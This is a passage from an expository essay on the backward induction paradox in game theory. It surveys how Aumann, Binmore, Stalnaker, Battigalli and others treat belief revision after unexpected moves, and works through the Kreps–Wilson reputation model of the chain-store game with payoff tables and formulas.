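The proof also requires us to judge players by what they know when their turn comes, not what they knew at the start. Aumann gives an example in which player 2 is initially unsure of player 1's plan. He may intend to continue and then take, or to stop but give if the last choice somehow arose. Before he moves, she doesn't know that continuing would be a mistake for her, because it would be the better reply to a player who gives. Once he has continued, she knows that he will take. So Aumann allows conduct to change a forecast, but only by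 eliminating possibilities that a player already recognised, never by showing her that she was wrong to exclude one.

The 1998 theorem implies almost nothing about player 2's expectations after a real surprise. Suppose that player 1 stops, and that he thinks there is one chance in four that she would have continued. Continuing would have been worth 1 + 3 × ¼ = 1.75 to him, so he was right to stop. Player 2 never had to choose, so any plan she had is consistent with her material rationality. All of this can be common knowledge. The theorem doesn't rule out that she might have continued because she would have read his continuing as a sign that he would give.

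Oddly, player 1 can believe that she is open to a bluff only if he doesn't intend to try one. If he intended to bluff by continuing, her choice would arise, common knowledge of rationality would apply to it, and he would know that she was going to stop.

### Binmore's answer

Binmore, in *Rationality and Backward Induction*, accepts that Aumann's 1995 conclusion follows from his premises, but thinks the model leaves out what keeps a rational player on the expected path, which is what would happen if he left it. If he did leave it, he would be behaving irrationally, and the others would be foolish to ignore the evidence. A model of rational players therefore has to describe irrational behaviour too. Aumann insists that his conclusions don't cover what players would do off the backward-induction path. Binmore replies that they then can't establish whether it is rational to stay on it. Discussing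 paradoxes of rationality in general, Dekel and Gul similarly argue that a player who considers departing from a prediction can't expect assumptions about his own behaviour to go on holding while he does so.

Binmore proposes a different equilibrium for the three-move game. Player 1 stops for certain, while player 2 would continue with probability 1/3 if she had the chance. Player 1 then expects 1 + 3 × 1/3 = 2 from continuing, the same as he gets by stopping, so neither choice is irrational. The outcome is the same as under backward induction, except that player 2 might continue if player 1 surprised her by doing so. Binmore argues that common knowledge of rationality gives no reason to reject this equilibrium. He also sees a practical advantage in it. On Aumann's view, perfect common knowledge leads to one result and the slightest relaxation may lead to a very different one, which allows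 theorists to dismiss experiments as irrelevant. If player 1 is already indifferent, a small relaxation can lead him to continue without a sharp break in the theory.

Much of this is compatible with Aumann's 1998 theorem, since player 1 stops in Binmore's equilibrium too. In the three-move game, Aumann and Binmore disagree mainly about what would have happened if player 1 had not stopped. Binmore later moved closer to Aumann's view, arguing in *Interpreting Knowledge in the Backward Induction Problem* (2011) that Aumann's claim can be justified if "knowledge" is suitably reinterpreted.

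### Knowledge that cannot be mistaken

Robert Stalnaker, a philosopher at MIT, also located the problem in the concept of knowledge. He writes in *Knowledge, Belief and Counterfactual Reasoning in Games* (1996) that deliberation requires reasoning about what would happen even in situations the agent knows will never arise. Aumann's concept of knowledge makes this difficult. If player 2 knows that player 1 will stop, he will stop, and the model has no state in which she finds out that he didn't. Belief revision begins when a player has to give up something she was sure of, and that can't happen if her knowledge is always true.

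Stalnaker proved, contrary to Aumann's theorem, that common knowledge of substantive rationality does not imply backward induction. Halpern (2000), in *Substantive Rationality and Backward Induction*, shows that both theorems are correct. Aumann and Stalnaker interpret the phrase "if the player were to reach this point, she would be rational there" differently. In a talk on the same subject, Halpern recalls a 1998 round table at which Aumann stated his theorem and Stalnaker then stated the opposite, apparently from the same definitions.

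A friendlier game shows the difference. Player 1 can stop, which gives both players a payoff of 2, or continue. Player 2 can then stop, which gives both 1, or continue. If player 2 continues, player 1 chooses between 0 for both and 3 for both. By backward induction, both players continue and get 3 each.

But suppose that both players are sure that player 1 will stop at the first move. If he continued, player 2 would conclude that he was behaving erratically, and she would give a probability of more than 2/3 to his choosing nothing at the end. She would therefore stop, and player 1 knows it, so he settles for 2. On Stalnaker's reading, both players are substantively rational, because player 2's choice would be the best one given what she would believe if she had to make it. On Aumann's reading, she is not. She knows at the start that player 1 would choose 3 over nothing, and Aumann judges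 her plan by that knowledge. His theorem therefore depends on her forecast of the last choice staying the same after a move she had thought impossible. (Responsive expectations are no blessing in this game, since they cost each player 1.)

### What happens if certainty replaces knowledge

If players can be certain of things that are false, even the prediction that player 1 stops may fail. Brandenburger begins with a bluff in the three-move game. (His payoffs for player 2 are all higher by 1, which makes no difference.) Player 1 plans to continue and then take. He expects player 2 to continue because he thinks she sees an even chance that he will give at the end, which would make continuing worth 3.5 to her and stopping 3. In fact, she expects him to take, so she stops and the bluff fails. Both players are rational and each believes that the other is, but player 1 doesn't believe that player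 2 believes him to be rational.

Brandenburger finds that adding the missing layers of belief in rationality doesn't bring back the prediction, at least if believing something means giving it probability 1. Suppose player 2 is certain that player 1 will stop because he expects her to stop. She then expects to get 0 whatever she plans, so planning to continue is no worse for her than planning to stop, and counts as rational. Player 1 may in fact be certain that she plans to continue, in which case he rationally continues, even though every layer is in place before the first move.

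A stricter standard would require player 2 to plan the best reply to whatever she would believe after a surprise. This doesn't help much, because certainty at the start places no limit on what she may believe after something she gave no chance of happening. Dekel and Gul consider common certainty the most natural assumption for games played in sequence, and they find the strategies consistent with it in two steps. The first step removes every strategy that is never better than some alternative and is sometimes worse. The second repeatedly removes strategies that are worse than some alternative in every case, until none remain. In the three-move game, the first step removes only "continue, then give", and the second removes nothing. Player 1 may therefore stop, or continue and then take, and player 2 may choose either of her moves.

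### Narrower defences

The trouble comes from what player 1's first move implies about him, so one remedy is to assume less about earlier moves. Balkenborg and Winter replace common knowledge of rationality with what they call forward knowledge of rationality. In the version of the game with a separate player 3 at the end, forward knowledge means that player 3 is rational, player 2 is rational and knows that player 3 is, and player 1 is rational and knows all of this. Player 2 doesn't need to know anything about player 1, so if he continues, he contradicts nothing she knew. Balkenborg and Winter prove that forward knowledge guarantees backward induction, and that any other condition on knowledge and rationality that guarantees it in all games with the same order of moves implies forward knowledge.

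Their model gives each player only one move. They do not regard this restriction as serious, and it may not matter for the mathematics, but it removes the situation that prompted the objection. In the original game, forward knowledge requires player 2 to know that player 1 will be rational at the end, immediately after player 1 has done something that seemed irrational.

Rabinowicz defends backward induction only for games in which it prescribes ending the game at every point. The centipede game qualifies, but the chain-store game and the repeated prisoner's dilemma do not. In the chain-store game, play moves on to the next town after the store accommodates an entrant, and in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, defecting doesn't end the game. In *Backward induction in games* (2000), Rabinowicz maintains that a careful logical reconstruction makes it very clear what is wrong with Aumann's proof.

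Broome and Rabinowicz applied a similar strategy to the centipede game. They agree that a common belief in rationality might not survive every possible course of play, but they assume that the players start with it and keep it as long as no one makes an irrational move. Suppose continuing were a rational first move in the three-move game. Player 2 would then still believe player 1 was rational and expect him to take at the third move, so she would take at the second. Player 1 can work this out in advance, so by continuing he would be choosing a payoff of 1 over a payoff of 2. Continuing therefore can't be rational.

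This avoids the original objection, because player 2 never has to trust someone who has acted irrationally. Player 1 might still hope that continuing would shake her confidence in his rationality. But if this hope made it rational for him to continue, then, by assumption, her confidence would not be shaken. He could profit only if she mistook a rational move for an irrational one. This happens in the example with certainty above, where player 2 is sure that he will stop, but Broome and Rabinowicz exclude it by assumption. Their modest premise about belief revision is that an observer should keep believing in a player's rationality if his surprising move was in fact rational. It leaves open whether observers can tell that the move was rational.

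Another reconstruction, in Mintoff's (1999) *Decision-making and the backward induction argument*, concerns the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Mintoff accepts, for the sake of argument, that players have no right to believe they will be rational in later rounds. He assumes only that they do not believe they will be irrational. On his account, a decision justifies a presumption about how one will behave, though later evidence can overturn it. He therefore concludes that two initially rational players would decide to always defect.

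It is easier to accept that players lack a belief in future irrationality than that they firmly believe in future rationality, but this weaker premise supports less if belief comes in degrees. In the three-move game, player 2 could think player 1 will probably take, and so not believe that he will act irrationally, yet still assign a probability of 0.4 to his giving. She should then continue, since 0.4 is above 1/3. Mintoff's conclusion follows only if the players also act on the presumption of rationality as though their remaining doubt were too small to matter.

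### What each side has to assume

Defenders of backward induction can show that player 1 stops in the centipede game without assuming that expectations are fixed. They need common knowledge, in Aumann's sense, that players will choose rationally wherever play actually goes, or a common belief in rationality that lasts until somebody acts irrationally. To show that player 2 would also stop if player 1 continued, they need her to expect him to stop at his next turn, whatever she has seen him do. Common knowledge of rationality at the start can't justify that expectation, because if he continued, there could not have been such common knowledge. The expectation needs another justification, such as Selten's assumption that mistakes are independent of one another.

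To reject the claim about player 2, critics need only show that a surprising move might reasonably lower her confidence in player 1. Showing that he should continue requires considerably more, because he must think there is at least a one-in-three chance that she will continue too, even though he himself intends to take. If he does continue for this reason, their rationality can't be common knowledge in Aumann's sense. A layer of belief in rationality may be missing, as in the bluff, or every layer may be in place while player 2 is certain of something false, such as that he will stop.

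## What may observers infer from a move they did not expect?

Player 2 might treat player 1's surprising move as an independent mistake and still expect him to take at the end, but she could also explain it in other ways. What she should think depends on how she revises her beliefs after seeing a move she had thought would not occur. Stalnaker (1998), in *Belief revision in games*, argues that whether a choice is rational depends on both the player's beliefs and her policy for revising them.

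Probability theory doesn't supply such a policy. The probability of a later move *a* after a history *h* is

$$P(a \mid h) = \frac{P(a \text{ and } h)}{P(h)}.$$

If player 2 was certain that player 1 would stop, *P*(*h*) is zero and the formula is undefined. Game theorists therefore specify what each player would believe at every point in the game. A player uses the formula to update her beliefs as long as she had given some chance to what happens, and adopts new beliefs when something happens that she had given no chance. The laws of probability allow almost any new beliefs, so a theory needs a further rule about which ones are reasonable.

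In *Backward Induction versus Forward Induction Reasoning* (2010), the game theorist Andrés Perea contrasts the two main rules for reasoning about an unexpected move. Under backward induction, an observer takes past choices as given and reasons only about what others will do from now on. Under forward induction, she looks for a sensible reason behind those choices and uses it to predict the next ones.

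### A game with four moves

Player 2 should make the same move under each rule in the three-move game, so comparing the rules requires a slightly longer game. *Strong Belief and Forward Induction Reasoning* (Battigalli and Siniscalchi, 2002) uses one from Reny in which two players alternately choose to stop or continue, with two turns each.

| Course of play | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets |
|---|---|---|
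| Player 1 stops at once | 3 | 0 |
| Player 1 continues, player 2 stops | 1 | 2 |
| Both continue, player 1 stops at his second turn | 2 | 1 |
| Player 1 continues again, player 2 stops at her second turn | 0 | 3 |
| Both continue at every turn | 4 | 0 |

Player 2 would stop at the last turn because she prefers 3 to 0. Player 1 would therefore stop at his second turn, to get 2 rather than 0. Expecting this, player 2 would stop at her first turn, to get 2 rather than 1, so player 1 stops at once and gets 3.

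Suppose that he continues instead. Player 2 can have 2 for certain by stopping. If she continues and stops at her next turn, she gets 3 if player 1 continues again and 1 if he doesn't. Let *r* be the probability she gives to his continuing again. She expects

$$1(1-r) + 3r = 1 + 2r,$$

which is at least 2 whenever *r* is at least 1/2. Her choice therefore depends on what his first move tells her about his second.

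### Expecting rational play from here on

Perea's version of the rule, which he calls common belief in future rationality, restricts what a player believes about her opponents' current and later choices but not what she believes about their earlier ones. At a given point, she believes in an opponent's future rationality if she is certain that every choice he makes from then on, including any he makes at the same time as hers, will be best for him given his own beliefs. Common belief in future rationality requires her to believe this of every opponent at every point in the game, to believe at every point that her opponents do the same, and so on.

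In the four-move game, player 2 must expect player 1 to choose rationally at his second turn and to believe then that she would stop at the end. She therefore expects him to stop, so *r* is zero and she stops.

One reason to require no particular belief about past moves is that, as Perea (2018) points out in the lecture slides *Epistemic Game Theory*, it may be impossible at some stages of a game to believe that an opponent has chosen rationally. The four-move game has a milder version of this problem. Player 2 can believe that player 1's first move was rational or that he thought she was rational, but not both. If he knew she would stop at the end, he could get at most 2 by continuing, when stopping would have given him 3.

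Perea (2014), in *Plausibility Orderings in Dynamic Games*, gives joint credit for the idea to the logicians Baltag, Smets and Zvesper, who published a version in 2009. They describe a "stable" belief in rationality, which a player can keep whatever moves they see, because it concerns only the choices still to come.

Bonanno's *A doxastic behavioral characterization of generalized backward induction* (2014) shows that the rule doesn't have to rely on plans for points that play never reaches, which were a main source of trouble for Aumann's theorem. A state in the paper describes only what the players actually do and what they believe when they do it. In games of perfect information without relevant ties, the players reach the backward-induction outcome if whoever moves is rational and expects later players to be rational, to expect the same of those after them, and so on.

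None of this explains why player 1 continued. Battigalli and De Vito (2021), in *Beliefs, Plans, and Perceived Intentions in Dynamic Games*, provide an explanation by separating a player's plan from his behaviour. They use three conditions:

- **Optimal planning:** the player works out his plan from the end of the game backwards, and it is best given what he expects of the others.
- **Consistency:** he does what he planned to do.
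- **Belief in continuation consistency:** after any history, he believes that the others will carry out their plans from then on, whether or not they have done so until then.

A rational player makes an optimal plan and follows it. When player 1 continues, player 2 concludes that he had planned to stop but failed to do so. She no longer thinks he has been rational, but she still thinks he has a good plan, to stop at his second turn, and expects him to follow it this time.

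This repairs one weakness in the arguments from common knowledge. A surprising move can destroy a common belief that everyone acts rationally, but it can't contradict a belief about how people plan, because nobody observes a plan directly. Battigalli and De Vito can therefore assume that the players keep a common belief in optimal planning throughout the game. They also assume a lasting common belief in continuation consistency, and prove that in perfect-information games without relevant ties the players then have the backward-induction plans and expectations at every point. These expectations are history-independent. But belief in continuation consistency amounts to assuming that one lapse is not evidence that another will follow. Battigalli and De Vito state this assumption more precisely than Selten did when he treated mistakes as independent, but they give no new reason to accept it.

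### Looking for a plan behind the move

Forward induction starts from the opposite presumption, that the player meant to do what he did. Battigalli and Siniscalchi define it using what they call strong belief. A player strongly believes something if she is certain of it at the start and remains certain after every history that doesn't contradict it. They compare it to a working hypothesis. In symbols,

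$$SB_i(E) = \bigcap_{h:\, E \cap [h] \neq \varnothing} B_{i,h}(E).$$

Here *E* is the hypothesis, [*h*] is the set of states in which history *h* occurs, and *B*<sub>*i,h*</sub>(*E*) is the set of states in which player *i* would be certain of *E* after seeing *h*. The intersection covers every history compatible with *E*.

Suppose player 2 strongly believes that player 1 is rational, in the sense that his plan is best given some beliefs, however odd. He has continued, so she looks for a rational plan that begins with continuing. "Continue, then stop" can't be one, because it brings him at most 2 and he could have had 3 by stopping at once. "Continue both times" brings him 4 if she also continues both times, and it can be his best plan if he thinks the chance that she will do so is at least 2/3. She concludes that this is his plan, so *r* is 1, and she continues, intending to stop at her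 next turn and collect 3.

Battigalli and De Vito call a player 1 with these beliefs a "simpleton". He plans well, but he naively assumes that player 2 will give up 3 at the end. She has kept her belief that he is rational by dropping her belief that he thinks she is rational.

An observer may be able to explain an unexpected move in more than one way. Battigalli and Siniscalchi choose between explanations using the best-rationalization principle, under which the observer credits a player with the highest degree of strategic sophistication that his moves allow. At the lowest degree, the player is rational. At the next, he also strongly believes that his opponents are rational. At the one after that, he also strongly believes that his opponents have reached the previous degree, and so on. When a move contradicts one degree, the observer falls back to the next one down. Player 1's first move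 in the four-move game is compatible only with the lowest degree, so player 2 assumes only that he is rational.

The order in which she gives up her beliefs therefore determines what she does. A foolish belief may not always be a better explanation than a clumsy action. Battigalli and Siniscalchi themselves say that the principle involves rather strong assumptions about belief revision, and they do not claim that it is the right form of forward induction.

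### The same outcome with different expectations

Player 1 stops at once under either rule, which gives him 3. If he continued and player 2 believed in his future rationality, she would stop at her next turn and he would get 1. If she used forward induction, she would continue and then stop at the last turn, so he could get at most 2. He could get more than 3 only if she chose 0 over 3 at the last turn, and he cannot expect that under either rule.

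Battigalli and Siniscalchi prove that in a game of perfect information where no player is indifferent between different endings, players who follow the best-rationalization principle to a high enough degree reach the backward-induction outcome. Battigalli had established the underlying equivalence in 1997.

The result concerns play in which everyone reasons in the same way, so player 2 never has to respond to a surprise. The rules can still give her different expectations after an unexpected move, and these matter once player 1 makes one. If he continued by accident, forward induction leads her to continue as well, and she gets 1 when stopping would have given her 2. Belief in his future rationality leads her to stop and get 2, but if he really is a simpleton, she could have had 3 by continuing.

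Forward induction doesn't always change what player 2 expects. Battigalli and Siniscalchi replace the payoffs of the four-move game with those of a centipede: (1, 0), (0, 2), (3, 1), (2, 4) and (5, 3), in the same order. Now player 1 might rationally continue because he expects her to continue once, after which he would stop and get 3. He doesn't have to expect her to blunder at the end. So when he continues, she assumes he is fairly sophisticated, expects him to stop at his next turn, and stops first, which is the backward-induction choice.

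The same happens in the three-move game. "Continue, then give" is never a rational plan, so under forward induction player 2 concludes that player 1 hopes she will continue and that he means to take, and she stops. In the chain-store game, entrant 20 can explain nineteen price wars by supposing that the store kept hoping to frighten the next entrant. But fighting her could not be part of such a plan, because nobody comes after her, so she enters, just as she would if she ignored the record. Neither rule leads players to suspect that someone who has departed from rational play may do so again, and the backward induction paradox depends on that suspicion.

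The two rules can lead to different outcomes if players move at the same time. Battigalli and De Vito discuss a well-known game in which Ann can stay out or go in, and if she goes in, she and Bob separately choose between a Chopin concert and a Mozart concert. Suppose Ann gets 2 by staying out. If both choose Chopin, she gets 3 and Bob gets 1. If both choose Mozart, she gets 1 and he gets 3. If they choose different concerts, both get nothing.

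Going in and choosing Mozart can bring Ann at most 1, so it is not a rational plan. Under forward induction, Bob sees her go in, concludes that she will choose Chopin and joins her there. Ann can foresee this, so she goes in. If Bob only has to believe in her future rationality, he may instead treat her going in as a slip and expect her to choose Mozart because she expects him to. He then chooses Mozart, and she does better to stay out. (Belief in future rationality is compatible with the Chopin outcome too.)

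This use of forward induction depends on what Bob thinks Ann might believe. Battigalli and Siniscalchi show that the argument fails if everyone takes it for granted that a rational Ann would never go in, because she would expect Bob to choose Mozart. If she does go in, Bob cannot explain her move by any rational plan. He may decide that she is irrational and could well choose Mozart, and then he may reasonably choose it too. So a firmly established custom of going to hear Mozart could keep Bob from inferring Ann's plan from her move.

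### Evidence without influence

An act can be evidence about another choice without influencing it. Player 1's first choice can therefore be evidence about his last, even though, as a defender of fixed expectations might point out, he makes the two choices separately, and continuing doesn't force him to give or make giving more attractive.

Stalnaker's 1996 paper distinguishes causal from evidential reasoning in games with three or more players. Some theories require that a player never treat information about one opponent's choice as relevant to what another opponent will do, usually because the opponents choose independently. Stalnaker accepts that if player 1 had chosen differently, this couldn't have influenced player 2, which he calls causal independence. But he argues that causal independence doesn't affect what a third person may reasonably infer about player 2 from player 1's choice,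 and that thinking otherwise confuses causal with evidential reasoning. He credits the same point to the philosopher Brian Skyrms.

Suppose two pupils from the same class sit an exam in separate rooms, and one makes an unusual mistake. An examiner who sees it should think the other pupil is more likely to have made it too, because the same teacher may have taught it to both of them. This is so even though one pupil's mistake can't cause the other's. If the examiner knew exactly what the teacher had said, she might learn nothing more about the second paper from the first.

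Two choices by the same person usually have common causes, which may include preferences, habits and an understanding of the game. So even if player 1's first move does not affect his last choice, player 2 needs a reason to ignore that move, namely a reason to think that whatever caused it will be absent when he makes his last choice.

Stalnaker's general view of games supports treating inferences from an unexpected move as ordinary inferences from evidence. In a passage that appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory*, he treats other people's acts, like chance events and natural disasters, as facts about an uncertain world. Someone can predict today's weather from yesterday's without thinking that yesterday's rain causes today's.

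Battigalli and De Vito require that a rational player's beliefs about others not depend on her own moves. If Ann goes in when she had planned to stay out, Bob may learn something about her, but she learns nothing about him. Without this condition, Ann might at first be sure that Bob would choose Chopin if she went in, yet expect to change her mind once she had gone in. She might then have no plan she would be willing to follow to the end.

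### One player's past and another player's future

Asheim and Brunnschweiler develop a theory of rational play that distinguishes between having one opponent and having two. They start with Dekel and Fudenberg's 1990 procedure, the same two-step removal of strategies that shows what common certainty of rationality allows. They add the requirement that each player's beliefs about different opponents be independent, so a player may learn about an opponent's next move from that opponent's earlier moves but not from anyone else's.

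They also assume that players are cautious, meaning that a player may give an opponent's plan a probability of zero but never dismisses it as impossible. Each player can therefore have a main belief and one or more reserve beliefs. The player turns to a reserve belief when events contradict the main one, or to choose between plans that are equally good under the main belief.

In the two-player version of the three-move game, the independence requirement has no effect, because player 2 has only one opponent. The procedure still removes only "continue, then give". Player 2 must give that plan a probability of zero at the start, but she doesn't have to think it impossible. Her main belief may be that player 1 stops, while in her reserve belief all three of his plans are equally likely. If he continues, she rules out stopping and thinks he is as likely to give as to take, which is enough for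 her to continue. Player 1 may expect this, so "continue, then take" remains a rational plan for him.

Now give the last move to player 3, who has the same payoffs as player 1. The procedure removes more:

1. Player 3 drops "give", because a cautious player allows for the possibility that play reaches the last choice, where taking is better.
2. Player 2 must expect player 3 to take. Because her beliefs about the two opponents are independent, seeing player 1 continue can't change this. She drops "continue".
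3. Player 1 now expects player 2 to stop, so he drops "continue" as well.

Only the backward-induction strategies are left. The second step depends on independence, which makes player 1's move uninformative about player 3, just as independent mistakes did in the chain-store game. Without independence, player 2 could consider two cases equally likely: player 1 continues and player 3 takes, or player 1 continues and player 3 gives. She would still consider both almost impossible at the start, but once player 1 had continued, she would think player 3 as likely to give as to take. She could then continue in the three-player game too.

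Asheim and Brunnschweiler prove that this holds more widely. In any perfect-information game without relevant ties where each player moves only once, only the backward-induction strategies survive. If some player moves more than once, other outcomes may survive. They also prove that the surviving strategies are exactly those that players can choose when there is common belief that everyone is rational, is cautious and has independent beliefs about different opponents.

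In their 2022 draft, Asheim and Brunnschweiler call their method the Independent Dekel–Fudenberg Procedure. In the version published in *Games and Economic Behavior* in 2023, they instead present the concept of "independently permissible strategies" and state the condition more generally, as players choosing only once on each path. A player may then have several decision points in the tree, provided that no single course of play passes through two of them.

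Each of the other two rules gives the same result in both versions of the three-move game. Belief in future rationality leads to the backward-induction strategies, and forward induction leads to the backward-induction outcome. Asheim and Brunnschweiler's theory matches the intuition that player 1's record matters because player 1 will move again. But it allows player 2 to draw that inference and does not require it, so she may also keep expecting him to take, and stop the game herself. The theory also does not show that inferences between different people are mistaken. It assumes independence, and for the reason Stalnaker gives, the fact that the players are separate people is not enough to justify that assumption.

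### Slips, traits and signals

A surprising move may be an isolated slip, a sign of a lasting trait or a deliberate signal. An observer who expects consistent play from then on favors the slip over any other explanation. An observer who uses forward induction favors any rational plan over a slip, even if the plan rests on an implausible belief. Both approaches rank the explanations in a fixed order, though an observer could instead weigh how likely each one is.

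Suppose that in the four-move game, one in a thousand people who play as player 1 is a simpleton, and the others continue by accident one time in a hundred. A surprising first move is then about ten times as likely to be an accident as to be deliberate, so *r* is about 1/11 and player 2 should stop. If accidents happen only one time in ten thousand, the odds are reversed, so *r* is about 10/11 and she should continue. She needs some idea of how often accidents and deliberate moves occur, but she doesn't have to decide in advance whether people in general are clumsy or calculating.

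Observers can reasonably treat an unexpected move as a slip when its cause is unlikely to be present next time. A trader who types an extra zero into an order will probably check the next one more carefully. The cause is also unlikely to recur if a player misread the rules and has since noticed, or if an organisation has replaced the official who made the decision. In such cases, the agent's next choice is better evidence of its preferences than its last one. The explanation becomes less plausible as surprises accumulate, since each requires a separate accident.

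Forward induction is most convincing when the player had time to think, gave up something the observer could see, and could gain from the move without relying on someone else's mistake. Ann's decision to go in meets these conditions. She gives up a certain 2, and her plan succeeds if Bob simply understands why. But with these payoffs, he should choose Chopin only if he thinks there is at least a 3/4 chance that she will choose it too. Player 1's first move in the four-move game is much weaker evidence of a plan, because it makes sense only if he expects player 2 to prefer nothing to 3. If he has shown that he understands the payoffs, a slip is the more plausible explanation.

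When the same person will soon face a similar choice, a lasting trait such as generosity, stubbornness or a mistaken idea of the game deserves more weight than either rule gives it. Player 2 can suppose that player 1 doesn't choose in the way she had assumed, so she doesn't need to find a rational plan that ends in giving. Asheim and Brunnschweiler's theory allows for this possibility but doesn't assign it a probability.

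## How can a small doubt about an agent make its conduct informative?

Economists who study reputation assign each possible trait a probability before play begins. In the three-move game, suppose a small fraction *ε* of the people who play as player 1 are givers, who always continue and always give. The rest have the ordinary payoffs. Player 2 knows the fraction but not whether the player 1 she faces is a giver.

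If he continues, she can revise her estimate with Bayes' rule. To find how likely an explanation is after seeing some evidence, she multiplies its earlier probability by the chance of that evidence if the explanation is true, and divides by the overall chance of the evidence. Givers continue for certain. If ordinary players continue with probability *x*, her belief that she has met a giver becomes

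$$q = \frac{\varepsilon}{\varepsilon + (1-\varepsilon)x}.$$

She continues only if *q* is at least 1/3. Ordinary players can't always stop in equilibrium, because *q* would then be 1, she would continue, and they would do better to continue too. They can't always continue either, because *q* would then be only *ε*, she would stop, and they would do better to stop first. In equilibrium they continue just often enough to keep *q* at 1/3, which makes *x* equal to 2*ε*/(1 − *ε*). She continues one time in three, which makes continuing worth exactly 2 to them.

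If one player in a hundred is a giver, ordinary players continue about 2% of the time. Backward induction is therefore almost right about what they do, and is wrong mainly about player 2, who would respond as she does in Binmore's equilibrium. The doubt has little effect because an ordinary player 1 can exploit it only once, whereas a chain store that fights in its first town can influence nineteen more entrants.

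### A store that might enjoy a price war

Two papers published together in 1982 added such a doubt to Selten's game. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, suppose that the store may be tough, meaning it would rather fight an entrant than share the market.

| What happens in a town | Entrant gets | Ordinary store gets | Tough store gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entrant stays out | 0 | *a* | *a* |
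| Entrant comes in, store accommodates | *b* | 0 | −1 |
| Entrant comes in, store fights | *b* − 1 | −1 | 0 |

Here *a* is greater than 1 and *b* lies between 0 and 1. Selten's payoffs fit this pattern. If we measure the store's payoffs relative to what it gets by accommodating and the entrant's relative to what she gets by staying out, and then halve them all, *a* is 1.5 and *b* is 0.5.

The store knows its own type, and the entrants start with a small probability that it is tough. Let *n* be the number of entrants who have yet to choose, including the one whose turn it is, and let *p<sub>n</sub>* be her belief that the store is tough. A tough store always fights. If the total chance of a fight is *F*, counting both types of store, then an entrant who comes in expects

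$$b(1-F) + (b-1)F = b - F,$$

so she stays out when *F* is greater than *b*.

With one entrant left, an ordinary store accommodates and only a tough store would fight, so *F* equals *p*<sub>1</sub>. The last entrant stays out if *p*<sub>1</sub> is greater than *b*.

With two entrants left, an ordinary store that accommodates the next one reveals its type. The last entrant then comes in, and the store gets 0 from both towns. If it fights instead, it loses 1 in this town but gains *a* in the last if that entrant stays out. If there is already enough doubt that *p*<sub>2</sub> is greater than *b*, the store fights for certain. The last entrant learns nothing from the fight, because both types would have fought, but she already had enough doubt to stay out.

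If *p*<sub>2</sub> is less than *b*, an ordinary store can't always fight, because the last entrant's belief would stay below *b*, she would come in, and the fight would gain nothing. It can't always accommodate either, because a fight would then prove that the store was tough, and an ordinary store would want to fight. So it fights at random, with the probability that raises the last entrant's belief to exactly *b* after a fight. She is then indifferent between entering and staying out, and stays out with probability 1/*a*. This makes the fight worth *a* × 1/*a* = 1 to the store, which equals its cost, so the store is willing to randomize.

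A tough store always fights, so by Bayes' rule the belief that the store is tough after a fight is *p*<sub>2</sub>/*F*, where *F* is the chance of a fight. For this belief to equal *b*, *F* must be *p*<sub>2</sub>/*b*. The entrant stays out when *F* is greater than *b*, which means *p*<sub>2</sub> is greater than *b*².

The same steps work for any larger *n*. An ordinary store fights for certain if *p<sub>n</sub>* is at least *b*<sup>*n*−1</sup>. Otherwise it mixes so that a fight raises the next entrant's belief to *b*<sup>*n*−1</sup>, which is her own threshold. The total chance of a fight is then

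$$F_n = \frac{p_n}{b^{\,n-1}},$$

and the present entrant stays out when

$$p_n > b^{\,n}.$$

Tough stores account for part of *F<sub>n</sub>*. To make up the rest, an ordinary store has to fight with probability

$$\frac{F_n - p_n}{1 - p_n} = \frac{(1-b^{\,n-1})\,p_n}{(1-p_n)\,b^{\,n-1}}.$$

A fight is again worth exactly 1 to an ordinary store. The next entrant stays out with probability 1/*a*, and the store gets *a* when she does. Nobody learns anything if she stays out, but the following entrant has a higher threshold and comes in. From then on, an ordinary store can expect no more than the 0 it would get by accommodating.

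### Twenty towns and a one per cent doubt

In this example, *b* = 0.5, there are twenty entrants, and they initially believe the store is tough with probability 0.01. The rows from town 16 onwards show what happens if every entrant from town 15 on enters and the store fights each one.

| Town | Entrants left, *n* | Entrant's belief | Threshold, 0.5<sup>*n*</sup> | Her decision | Chance of a fight if she enters | Belief after a fight |
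|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–13 | 20–8 | 0.01 | 0.0039 or less | Stay out | 1 | 0.01 |
| 14 | 7 | 0.01 | 0.0078 | Stay out | 0.64 | 0.0156 |
| 15 | 6 | 0.01 | 0.0156 | Enter | 0.32 | 0.0313 |
| 16 | 5 | 0.0313 | 0.0313 | Indifferent | 0.5 | 0.0625 |
| 17 | 4 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | Indifferent | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| 18 | 3 | 0.125 | 0.125 | Indifferent | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 19 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | Indifferent | 0.5 | 0.5 |
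| 20 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Indifferent | 0.5 | – |

The first fourteen entrants stay out. An ordinary store would certainly fight any of the first thirteen. It might accommodate the fourteenth, but the chance of a fight is still 0.64, which is too high for her to enter. Entrant 15 enters. If the store accommodates her, everyone learns that it is ordinary, and the last five enter too.

An ordinary store gets 14*a* on average from the whole game. In Selten's original units, that is 14 × 5 + 6 × 2 = 82, compared with 40 if it accommodates everyone.

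Nobody fights in the first fourteen towns, and entrant 15 still sees a 1% chance that the store is tough, just as entrant 1 did. The early entrants stay away because an ordinary store would fight them to avoid being found out, not because they have come to think the store is tough. Since both types would start a price war in those towns, observers would learn about the store's type only if it accommodated an entrant.

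This also changes what entrant 20 should infer from nineteen price wars. If her expectations don't depend on history, she ignores them. If ordinary stores fight only by accident, she becomes almost sure that this store has a habit of fighting. Here she knows that an ordinary store may fight to look like a habitual fighter, and she puts the probability that this one has the habit at exactly 1/2.

Even a very small initial doubt can deter entry if the game is long. Each extra town halves the doubt needed, so an initial doubt of one in a thousand protects the store in all but the last nine towns, and one in a million in all but the last nineteen. With only twenty towns, a one-in-a-million doubt would deter only the first entrant.

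The store must also care enough about later towns. If it values each town less than 1/(*a* + 1) as much as the one before (40% with Selten's payoffs), an ordinary store accommodates the first entrant who comes in.

### Surprises, and opponents with something to prove

In this equilibrium the store never accommodates in the first thirteen towns, so Bayes' rule doesn't determine what the next entrant should believe if it does. Kreps and Wilson assume that she takes accommodation as proof that the store is ordinary, and that no later fight can change her mind. They describe this choice as somewhat arbitrary, though not entirely free. If a store already known to be ordinary could raise the doubt above 1/2 by fighting in town 19, it would do so, and this would no longer be an equilibrium.

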